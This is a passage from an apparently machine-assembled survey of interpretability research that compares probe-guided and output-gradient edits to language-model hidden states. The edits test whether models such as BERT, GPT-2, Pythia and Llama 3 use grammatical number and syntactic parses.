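Here $s$ is $+1$ for a plural target and $-1$ for a singular one, and $\alpha$ sets how far the state moves onto the target's side. With $\alpha = 1$, an edit towards "singular" changes a component of 3 on the plural side to −3. Because the method collects many directions, it can edit several linear copies of the same information, which dropout probes are also meant to do.

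The table gives the scores in BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. The last two methods, INLP and RLACE, are designed to remove grammatical number from the state instead of reversing it, so the ideal result is that a validation probe gives both labels equal probability.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
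| PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

FGSM changed the subject's number almost as completely as AlterRep did, but it damaged the other noun's number far more. This may be partly because FGSM's update rule also changes entries that matter little to the guiding probe, while AlterRep changes the embedding only along its chosen directions.

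PGD's lower completeness is surprising because it is the stronger attack on the probe that guides it, and both methods had the same distance limit of 0.112. This may be because PGD's repeated steps exploit details of the guiding probe that the validation probe does not share. If so, PGD would have the higher completeness of the two methods when measured with the guiding probe.

BERT's final layer was an exception. The version of the study published in 2025 also covers GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, and in the final layer of all four models, the gradient edits were the most reliable. PGD reached a reliability of 0.98 in GPT-2, compared with 0.43 for AlterRep. In the largest Pythia (6.9 billion parameters), FGSM scored 0.95 and AlterRep 0.52. The update rule therefore cannot fully explain FGSM's poor selectivity in BERT, because the same rule caused little damage elsewhere.

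These scores don't apply directly to Tucker and colleagues' parse edits, which used structural probes and had no distance limit. But a validation probe for number could show whether an edit towards the plural parse had directly changed the number stored at the blank in "The woman saw the boy and the dog ____ falling", if the probe were applied there right after the edit.

### Why the order changes near the output

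Gradient edits were more reliable than AlterRep in BERT's layers 1 to 9, but AlterRep was more reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that the way BERT encodes the property may change across layers. A middle layer's hidden state still passes through many non-linear operations, so the model can store grammatical number there in a form that no linear probe reads well. By the final layer, any information that decides between output words has to be linearly separable, which suits a linear method like AlterRep.

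They acknowledge that this argument does not fit all their results. In GPT-2, AlterRep became much less reliable in the final layer, where it should do best if the argument is right. The architectures make the contrast with BERT harder to explain, because GPT-2 computes its word scores from the normalised final state with a single matrix, whereas BERT applies another non-linear layer first. The pressure towards a linear form should therefore be greater in GPT-2. The argument also covers only half of the reversal, since it gives a reason for AlterRep to do well near the output but not for gradient edits to alter the other noun's number so much.

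Gradient edits might have done better because the validation probes favoured them. In the main experiments, the validation probes had hidden layers, like the probes that guided the gradient edits, so both might have relied on the same non-linear information. Canby and colleagues repeated the comparison in BERT and Pythia-160M with linear validation probes. The methods' scores and order stayed very similar, although AlterRep's lead in BERT's last layers shrank. The type of validation probe is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage of gradient edits in the other layers.

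### From validation scores to verb choices

The researchers also ran the edited final-layer states through the rest of the model and checked which verb form it preferred. Before the edits, BERT chose the correct form in 98.62% of the sentences. Since the edits always aimed at the wrong grammatical number, a successful edit should make the model choose the wrong form.

More complete edits lowered accuracy further, and both gradient edits and AlterRep could reduce it almost to zero, meaning that the verb almost always matched the target number. This is stronger evidence than a fall to 50%, which general damage could cause by making the model guess.

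In Pythia-160M, however, the gradient edits affected verb choice most at distance limits above the most reliable one. At these higher limits, completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity was much lower. An experimenter who tuned the limit to get the largest change in output would therefore damage the other noun more than necessary. It is better to choose the most reliable limit with validation probes first, and then look at the model's output. Canby and colleagues present this as an alternative to Tucker and colleagues' 2021 approach of pushing edits to full strength.

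Even a clean edit in the final layer reveals little about syntax. The model uses that layer's hidden state to choose the missing word, so a probe trained to read the subject's number may instead read the number of the verb the model has already selected. The labels cannot distinguish the two, because a correct verb always matches its subject. So if flipping this information changes the verb form, that does not show how the model found the subject. Canby and colleagues wanted to compare editing methods and do not claim to show this. They note that edits in earlier layers might have affected verb choice differently, but for those layers they report only the edits' reliability, not their effect on the verb.

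### Less consistent results in Llama 3 and a small Pythia

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same scores to Pythia-70M and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They edited the final layer and used the Wikipedia agreement sentences and tests from CausalGym, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical property. A pair might begin "John walked because" and "Jane walked because", and continue with "he" or "she".

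The table includes three of the CausalGym tests. In the first, a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. The second covers subordination, where an opening word such as "while" means a main clause must follow. The third covers filler-gap dependencies, where a word such as "what" must match an empty place later in the sentence, as in "I know what the boy sat beside". The sentences in the second and third tests include a prepositional phrase.

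| Test | Model | FGSM completeness | FGSM selectivity | PGD completeness | PGD selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia agreement | Llama 3 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Wikipedia agreement | Pythia-70M | 0.44 | 0.996 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | Llama 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | Pythia-70M | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subordination | Llama 3 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.995 | 0.53 |
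| Subordination | Pythia-70M | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Filler-gap | Llama 3 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Filler-gap | Pythia-70M | 0.45 | 0.995 | 0.46 | 0.93 |

(For PGD on Pythia's Wikipedia sentences, the paper's appendix gives 0.54 and 0.41 instead. These are identical to the Llama 3 figures, so they are probably a copying error.)

The edits failed in opposite ways on the last two tests. In Pythia, FGSM hardly changed the subordination property, and its selectivity is high because an edit with so little effect barely disturbs other properties. In Llama 3, FGSM changed the filler-gap property almost completely, but it also moved the other validation probe's prediction 95% of the greatest possible distance. If the output had then changed, the experimenter could not have attributed the change to the filler-gap property.

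The perfect selectivity on the relative-clause test is weaker evidence than it looks. In the CausalGym tests, the property to preserve was the category of the most recent preposition before the missing word, with five categories including "none". Sentences that test agreement across a relative clause probably contain no prepositions, so they would all have the same label. A validation probe trained on a single label predicts that label whatever the edit does. All four methods scored exactly 1 on this test in both models, as they would if every label were the same.

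Khorasani and colleagues attribute part of the inconsistency to the guiding probes. Most were more than 90% accurate, but accuracy fell to about 70% on some of the Pythia tests, which made FGSM, PGD and AlterRep unstable. The researchers then trained the probes on more of the available sentences, which improved their accuracy. An inaccurate probe is a problem for a method that follows the probe's gradient, because the edit moves the state towards a label that the probe often gets wrong. But inaccurate probes cannot explain the low selectivity in Llama 3, where the probes were accurate.

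The choice of distance limits may also have affected the results. Khorasani and colleagues list only three (0.5, 1 and 10), whereas Canby and colleagues tried 29 between 0.005 and 5 and found the best results in BERT at 0.112. A search over three values could easily miss a method's best setting. This might help explain why FGSM's reliability on the Wikipedia sentences was only 0.61 in Pythia-70M, while Canby and colleagues measured at least 0.92 in three larger Pythia models. The difference in model size may also help explain the gap.

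These figures measure only how well the edits changed what validation probes can read. Khorasani and colleagues did not measure the models' outputs, so their study gives no evidence on whether Llama 3 uses subject number or any other property in the table.

### Following the output instead of a probe

Khorasani and colleagues were mainly interested in an alternative that needs no guiding probe. It follows the gradient of the model's own word scores. For a sentence about a key, the source word might be "is" and the target word "are". In the final layer, each word's score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, so the margin between the two words is

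$$m(h) = (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})\cdot h + b_{\text{are}} - b_{\text{is}}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and bias that the model uses for each word. The gradient is the difference between the two weight vectors, $d = w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$. After $K$ steps of size $\eta$ up this gradient, the hidden state and the margin are

$$h' = h + K\eta\, d, \qquad m(h') = m(h) + K\eta\,\|d\|^2$$

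Suppose the weights are $(1, 2)$ for "are" and $(2, 0)$ for "is", the biases are zero, and the hidden state is $(1.5, 0.5)$. Then "are" scores 2.5 and "is" scores 3, so the model predicts "is". The gradient of the score for "are" minus the score for "is" is $(-1, 2)$. A step of size 0.1 along it moves the state to $(1.4, 0.7)$, where both words score 2.8. A second step moves it to $(1.3, 0.9)$, where "are" scores 3.1 and "is" scores 2.6.

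The edit works better when it lowers the source word's score as well as raising the target's. If the weights for "is" were exactly twice those for "are", an edit designed only to raise "are" would raise "is" twice as much. For Llama 3 on the Wikipedia sentences, dropping the source word from the objective reduced completeness from 0.94 to 0.74 and barely changed selectivity.

The full version was more reliable than any of the probe-guided methods on these sentences. The table gives its results next to AlterRep's.

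| Model | Output-gradient completeness | Output-gradient selectivity | AlterRep completeness | AlterRep selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.995 | 0.32 |

It was not always the most reliable method. On the filler-gap test with a prepositional phrase, AlterRep was more reliable in Llama 3, and FGSM and PGD were slightly more reliable in Pythia.

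### Why an output-gradient edit is not a test of use

The output-gradient edit forces the model's output to change, unlike an edit through a probe. In the final layer, every step raises the margin of "are" over "is" by $\eta\|d\|^2$, so with enough steps "are" must become more likely than "is" in any model whose weights for the two words differ.

The vector $d$ contains only the weights for the two words, so the edit has the same direction for "The key", "The key to the cabinets" and a string of random words. A model that ignores subjects and makes each verb agree with the nearest noun would switch from "is" to "are" under this edit just as easily as a model that tracks the subject. In earlier layers, the direction does depend on the sentence because the gradient passes through the layers above, but the edit is still computed directly from the output that the experimenter wants to test.

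Khorasani and colleagues argue that a probe may draw its boundary between "singular" and "plural" in a different place from the model, and that following the model's own scores avoids this mismatch. That is an advantage when the goal is to steer the model. But a study of whether the model uses what the probe detects has to test for a mismatch, so it can't use a method that rules one out in advance.

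The validation scores provide some evidence, because the output-gradient edit was not designed to change the validation probe's prediction. A completeness of 0.94 means that moving the state from one verb form towards the other also changed the probe's prediction of the subject's number. This resembles a counterfactual embedding in reverse, because the edit targets the output and the effect is measured on the probe. It suggests that the probe and the output matrix share features in the final layer. But the probe may only be detecting the number of the coming verb, so the overlap is weak evidence that the model got that number from the subject.

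The method's use for steering shows the same gap. In a version for editing text, the gradient from later words also changes the hidden states before them. Asked to replace "was" with "were" in "Today, he was upset and left the room", it produced "Today, we were upset and left the room", which is grammatical. Asked to change "his" to "her" in a sentence about a boy with a red shirt, it wrote that the boy "took her own bag" and began the next sentence with "She". Khorasani and colleagues take "She" as a sign that the edit had completely changed the gender encoded in the hidden state, but the model could also have written "She" because "her" was already in the text. The edit had changed the pronoun but not the subject that determines its gender, which was still "the boy".

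Experiments on truthfulness show that an edit can mislead when researchers optimise it for the model's output. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. They trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They first moved each head's output along the difference between its average states for true and false answers. Editing the selected heads improved the model's answers more than editing random heads, which seemed to show that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

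They then trained the edits directly to make true answers more probable and false ones less so. At the 16 selected heads, these edits worked about as well as training the whole model for truthfulness, but they often worked just as well at 16 random heads. When only one head was edited, five of 24 randomly chosen heads matched the fully trained model, and none of those five had an accurate probe. The success of a trained edit was therefore no evidence that the edited heads encoded truthfulness.

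Like a counterfactual embedding, the earlier, untrained edits do not target the output, and they did distinguish between the two groups of heads. But Wang and Veitch warn against reading much into the difference between the groups. The probes and the untrained edits came from the same hidden states, so at a head with a poor probe, the edit's direction may have been too noisy to work, regardless of what the head contributes to truthful answers. The same caution applies to the failed edits in Pythia-70M, where some of the guiding probes were only 70% accurate.

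## When a changed output shows that a model uses syntax

Suppose an edit moves BERT's hidden states for "When the dog scratched the vet ____ ran" towards the parse in which the vet ran, and "immediately" becomes more probable in the blank. The conclusion that BERT uses the parse depends on four premises. Each can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own control.

| Premise | How it can fail | Control |
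|---|---|---|
| The edit changed the parse | The probe reads something that usually accompanies the parse | Unseen templates in which the two come apart |
| The edit changed little else | Other information in the hidden states changed too | Neutral continuations, which should keep their probability |
| The edited state is one the model could be in | Later layers react as they never do to real text | A check on activity in the later layers |
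| The output moved as the grammar predicts | General damage happened to favour the expected word | The opposite parse, and a random edit of equal size |

Completeness and selectivity scores help check that the edit changed the parse and little else, but they are limited to what other probes can detect. Even if every premise holds, the conclusion applies only to the tested sentences and the edited layer.

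### What an unchanged output shows

If the output stays the same, the conclusion that the model ignores the parse needs different premises:

- The edit changed the parse in every form that the later layers can read.
- The model had not already used the parse below the edited layer, and no unedited state restored it afterwards.
- The output had room to change, and the experimenter measured the words that would have shown the change.

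An unchanged output is weaker evidence that a model doesn't use syntax than a changed output is that it does. The output can change if the edit alters just one feature that the probe and the model share. But an unchanged output counts against use only if the edit altered every feature that matters, and redundant copies of the parse make that hard to guarantee.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the usual test of causation, which asks whether the effect would still have happened without the cause. If two people throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once, neither throw passes the test, because either one alone would have broken the bottle. Researchers have also found backup attention heads in language models that take over only when another head fails. Disabling the main head has little effect on the output, even though the model was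 using it.

Mueller recommends intervening in both directions, by removing a feature where it is active and adding it where it is not. Suppose a model predicts "were" if either of two features signals a plural subject. If both signal a plural, editing one to singular changes nothing. If both signal a singular, editing that same feature to plural produces "were". An experimenter who tried only the first edit would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the feature.

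It is less clear how far these problems affect edits that follow a probe's gradient, and Mueller leaves this open. If an edit changes the states of all words at one layer, information cannot bypass that layer, but the edit can still leave some features within the layer unchanged.

### Is the edit an adversarial example?

The edit uses the same computation as an adversarial attack. Tucker and colleagues address this similarity in their 2021 paper. They argue that both parses are valid, so the edit is not designed to cause a mistake, and that it is evidence that the model uses syntax only if the model's output changes together with the probe's prediction.

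The argument from valid parses is weaker than it seems, because a parse can be valid for a sentence even when the edited vector is unlike anything the model computes for any sentence.

Requiring the probe and the output to change together is a better defence. There is no reason to expect an arbitrary disturbance to make adverbs more likely after an edit towards one parse and pronouns more likely after an edit towards the other. Still, adversarial images made for one classifier often cause errors in another, so an edit that exploits a quirk of the probe might exploit a similar quirk in BERT's later layers.

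Comparison with a random edit of equal size cannot distinguish a genuine change of parse from an adversarial edit. Image classifiers usually tolerate random noise of a size at which adversarial changes fool them, so an adversarial edit would change the output more than a random one, just as a genuine change of parse would. A stricter comparison would use a probe trained on arbitrary labels, like those in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. An edit through that probe would be optimised just as much but should favour neither parse.

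### States outside the normal range

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common kinds of intervention and found that all three produced states outside the model's normal range. Such departures are hard to avoid. For example, if a model's normal states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, combining the first entry of $(r, 0)$ with the second entry of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc.

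Leaving the normal range is harmless if the later layers ignore the direction of the change. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on normal inputs but can affect the output. In their example, a small network answers "A" if the sum of three ReLU units is above zero. Normal inputs of class A activate one of the first two units, and no normal input activates the third, which adds the first two entries of the hidden state and subtracts the last two. One normal state of class B is $(0, 0, 1, 0)$. Adding the difference between the two classes' average states gives

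$$(0, 0, 1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$$

The third unit now has the value $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5$, while the other two stay at zero. The network outputs "A", as the experimenter hoped, but through a computation it never uses for real inputs of class A.

Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) built such pathways into GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After an edit, the researchers switched the pathways off to see whether the edit's success had depended on them. They tested subject-verb agreement, with prompts like "The keys near the cabinet", and the choice between "he" and "she".

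An edited state's distance from the nearest normal states could not be used to identify false successes. On the pronoun task, the false successes, which worked through a planted pathway, tended to lie closer to normal states than genuine successes did in all four models.

A test of the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each neuron's activity in normal runs with the same answer. They then reran the edited state with every neuron held within its range and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. When the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal ranges, the test ranked a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time. It usually did much worse when only the combination of values was abnormal.

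Testing the opposite parse would not reveal every hidden pathway either. One pathway could make "were" more likely after an edit towards the plural parse, and another could make "was" more likely after an edit towards the singular parse. The results would then match the grammar's predictions exactly.

The risk for parse edits depends on how the researcher makes them. Liu and Chen did not test edits made through a probe. The clearest failures they found came from distributed alignment search (DAS), a form of causal abstraction analysis that trains the edit to produce the required output. When they trained it on models whose planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. Unlike a probe loss, this training rewards any route to the required output.

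But an edit can trigger a hidden pathway even when it wasn't trained to find one. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the original models and applied the edits to the altered ones, at up to four times the normal strength. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, the same kinds of pathway dominated 39% to 77% of the successes on pronouns and 2% to 24% of those on agreement. This is a reason to be wary of edits that continue until the probe loss stops falling, as the BERT edits did in 2021.

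These percentages do not measure how common hidden pathways are, because the researchers made the planted ones easy to trigger. With one exception, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard edits in the unmodified models relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was DAS on Qwen2.5-7B when it could not use the direction it had found before or the main direction in which hidden states vary. There, 49 of its 154 successes on agreement relied on such neurons. The low figures are only partly reassuring, because the same test caught at most 2.6% of the false successes that kept every neuron within its range.

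In GPT-2, a penalty on abnormal activity in the later layers cut the share of pronoun successes that relied on these pathways from nearly all to under 5%. However, the penalty compares this activity with activity in normal runs that give the target answer, so adding it to a parse edit would reward the output that the experimenter wants to test. When studying whether a model uses syntax, it is safer to make the edit without the penalty and check the later layers afterwards.

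### Correlated features and expressive probes

A probe can be perfectly accurate and still rely partly on the wrong feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) for linear probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training examples. If a linear boundary separates the labels perfectly, a logistic probe approaches the same solution after long training.

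For example, let the first entry of a hidden state encode the number of the subject, and the second the number of another noun. Half of the plural subjects have the state $(1, 0.5)$ and half have $(3, -0.5)$. Singular subjects have the same states with the signs reversed. The first entry alone separates the labels perfectly, with a margin of 1. The second matches the label only half the time, but it does match in the examples nearest the boundary. Weights proportional to $(2, 1)$ increase the margin to

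$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2}} = 1.118$$

so a probe that maximises the margin uses both entries. A gradient edit through this probe changes the second entry by half as much as the first. Balancing the training data would not prevent this, because the data in the example are already balanced.

Kumar and colleagues found that erasing a property, on tasks such as sentiment analysis, also removed features the main task needed. If the property was correlated strongly enough with the task, erasure could reduce a classifier to guessing. Accuracy can therefore fall after erasure even if the model never used the property. Gradient edits have the same weakness because they also follow the probe's weights.

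Comparing opposite parses does not help here, because a correlated feature would change along with the parse. A better control uses sentences in which the parse and the correlated feature do not change together, or in which the same kind of edit should produce a different kind of output. The BERT experiments partly did this by applying the same probes to coordination and garden-path sentences. A shortcut through the verb's number could explain only the coordination results, and each additional construction tested makes it less plausible that separate shortcuts explain all the results.

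Expressive probes raise a related worry because more powerful edits may cause more "collateral damage" to other information, as Davies and Khakzar (2024) argue in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. They cite the method of Tucker and colleagues as a case where such damage is hard to distinguish from an effect of the target property. This risk is theoretical, and non-linear probes mostly had higher reliability scores in the measurements by Canby and colleagues. A probe's complexity is still worth reporting. Sutter and colleagues found that as the training of Pythia models progressed, simpler maps were enough to match the proposed algorithm perfectly. Knowing the simplest probe whose edits work may therefore be more informative than knowing only that some probe's edits work.

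Neutral continuations show whether an edit's side effects reach the output, which can happen even when the edit has a narrow target. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) found that interventions aimed at gender also changed how models continued unrelated text. In BERT, an experimenter could mask a second word whose identity does not depend on the parse and check that the model still predicts it after the edit.

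### Number without structure

Davies and Khakzar also point out that interventions on two different properties can have the same effect on the output, and then the effect cannot show which property is responsible. Subject-verb agreement has this problem. Suppose editing the state of "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet" changes the predicted verb from "are" to "is". The verb then depends on the number stored for "keys", but the model may have chosen "keys" over "cabinet" by analysing the phrase or by simply taking the first noun. The LSTM repair has the same limitation, because the experimenters identified the subject themselves and edited the network there.

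New templates can separate these explanations. In "Behind the cars the tree ____ falling", the first noun is "cars" but the subject is "tree". If the model finds subjects by structure, the verb should change when "tree" becomes plural but not when "cars" becomes singular. If it treats the first noun as the subject, the verb should change with "cars" and not with "tree". A model that picks the first noun without a preposition in front of it would also pass this test, so one new template is not enough.

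Tucker and colleagues' coordination sentences avoid the problem in another way, because the verb's number depends on the parse rather than on any single noun. The garden-path sentences avoid it more fully, because the choice between an adverb and a pronoun does not involve number.

### Responding to a feature and relying on it

A model that responds to an edit may hardly use the edited feature on ordinary text, even if the edit triggers no hidden pathway. Suppose the score of "immediately" minus the score of "she" is

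$$10a + b$$

where $a$ reflects the meanings of the words and is usually close to 1 or −1, and $b$ reflects the parse and stays between −0.1 and 0.1 on real text. An edit that raises $b$ to 20 decides the outcome whatever the words mean. The model does respond to the parse, but on real text the parse contributes about 1% of the score.

An experimenter can detect this by keeping $b$ within its normal range, where the edit would hardly change the output. Two other interventions support different inferences. Erasing a property tests only whether ordinary outputs depend on it. Swapping in a state from another sentence, as when Mueller replaces the state for "manager" with the one for "managers", uses values the model really computes, but it also carries over every other difference between the sentences.

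Grant and colleagues show that the same edit can be harmless in one context and change the output in another. They advise researchers to repeat edits in different contexts and report how far the edited states diverge from normal ones. Mueller recommends using data that do not all follow one template. Such data would also show whether the feature matters outside a few constructed sentences.

The objection does not affect the claim that setting a feature is enough to control the output. It does matter for the claim that a model uses syntax when it reads or writes ordinary text, because a large response to a strong edit is not enough to support that claim. The question-answering experiment offers some evidence that the model does use syntax in this way, because supplying the correct parse fixed some of the mistakes the model made without an edit.

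### Probe accuracy and grammar in 32 models

Another way to study ordinary use is to compare many models. If models rely on the parses that probes find, those with more accurate probes should be better at grammar. Agarwal and colleagues compared 32 models and did not find this pattern for the linear distance probe. Their grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs and measures how often a model gives the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability.

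Two other syntax probes, a constrained version of the distance probe and one that picks out each word's head, did not predict the scores either. When Agarwal and colleagues examined the 13 grammatical phenomena separately, they found a significant relationship only for anaphor agreement, which matches words like "himself" to the nouns they refer to. They found almost no relationship for subject-verb agreement. The one positive result is doubtful because a control probe with no syntactic task, trained to recover distances between context-free word vectors, significantly predicted how well models handled irregular word forms.

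Individual sentences gave a similar result. For difficult agreement and filler-gap sentences, the researchers checked whether the distance probe found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of four test sets, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed on only 40% to 60% of the pairs for most models, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

Agarwal and colleagues made no edits. They remark that their results were mostly negative, so they had no correlation whose causes they could investigate further. But each model could still make causal use of its parses without a correlation across models. If all 32 models used their parses equally well, the differences in their scores would have to come from something else, and probe accuracy would not predict them. A strong correlation would not have shown that the models use their parses either, because better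 training could improve both the probes' accuracy and the models' grammar.

Researchers running causal tests therefore cannot use probe accuracy to predict in which models or sentences an edit will work. Results from the dropout probes for BERT had already suggested this. The mismatches between probe and model also suggest a new experiment. Where the probe fails to find the link between subject and verb and the model chooses the wrong verb, an edit that supplies the link should correct some of the errors. Where both succeed, an edit that removes the link should cause errors. If neither edit has an effect, the probe and the model probably rely on different features.

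### The dispute over "counterfactual"

Some researchers object to the name "counterfactual embedding". Judea Pearl, whose work on causation supplied much of the vocabulary, distinguishes three levels of causal reasoning. Association is about what tends to occur together, intervention is about what happens when someone changes a variable, and counterfactuals are about what would have happened on a particular past occasion. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that research on language models often uses these terms imprecisely. By Pearl's definitions, training a probe is association and editing a hidden state is intervention.

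The difference matters because language models usually choose words at random, according to their probabilities. Ravfogel and colleagues separate the randomness from the rest of the computation by adding random noise $U(w)$ to the score $\phi(w)$ of each word $w$ and choosing the word with the highest total:

$$\text{chosen word} = \underset{w}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\big(\phi(w) + U(w)\big)$$

If the noise added to each word's score follows a Gumbel distribution, choosing the word with the highest total gives each word its usual probability. A strict counterfactual keeps the noise from the original occasion and changes only the scores. Suppose "is" scores 2 and "are" scores 1, and the noise is 0.3 for "is" and 0.9 for "are". The totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the model writes "is". If an edit changes the scores to 1.5 and 1.2, the totals with the same noise are 1.8 and 2.1, and the model would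 have written "are". Treated as an intervention, the same edit lowers the probability of "is" from 73% to 57%, which does not determine what the model would have written on that occasion. Nobody observes the noise, so the method infers plausible values from the text the model produced. The answer also depends on the assumed noise mechanism, because two mechanisms can give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals.

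Others use "counterfactual" more broadly. Mueller uses it for any activation that a component would not naturally have for the given input. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) uses "counterfactual representation" for a state that an edit has moved into the region of another class. Khorasani and colleagues sometimes follow this usage but add in a footnote that their experiments are more accurately called interventions.

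The terminology matters little for testing causal use, because the experiments on BERT and GPT-2 compare probabilities before and after an edit, and that requires only an intervention. But the name "counterfactual embedding" can also suggest that the edited vector is the one the model would have computed if the sentence had the other parse. BERT and GPT-2 always compute the same hidden states for the same words, so there is no second state for the other parse to compare with the edit. The closest substitute is a sentence whose punctuation settles the parse, such as "When the dog scratched, the vet immediately ran", but its hidden states also reflect the added comma and adverb.
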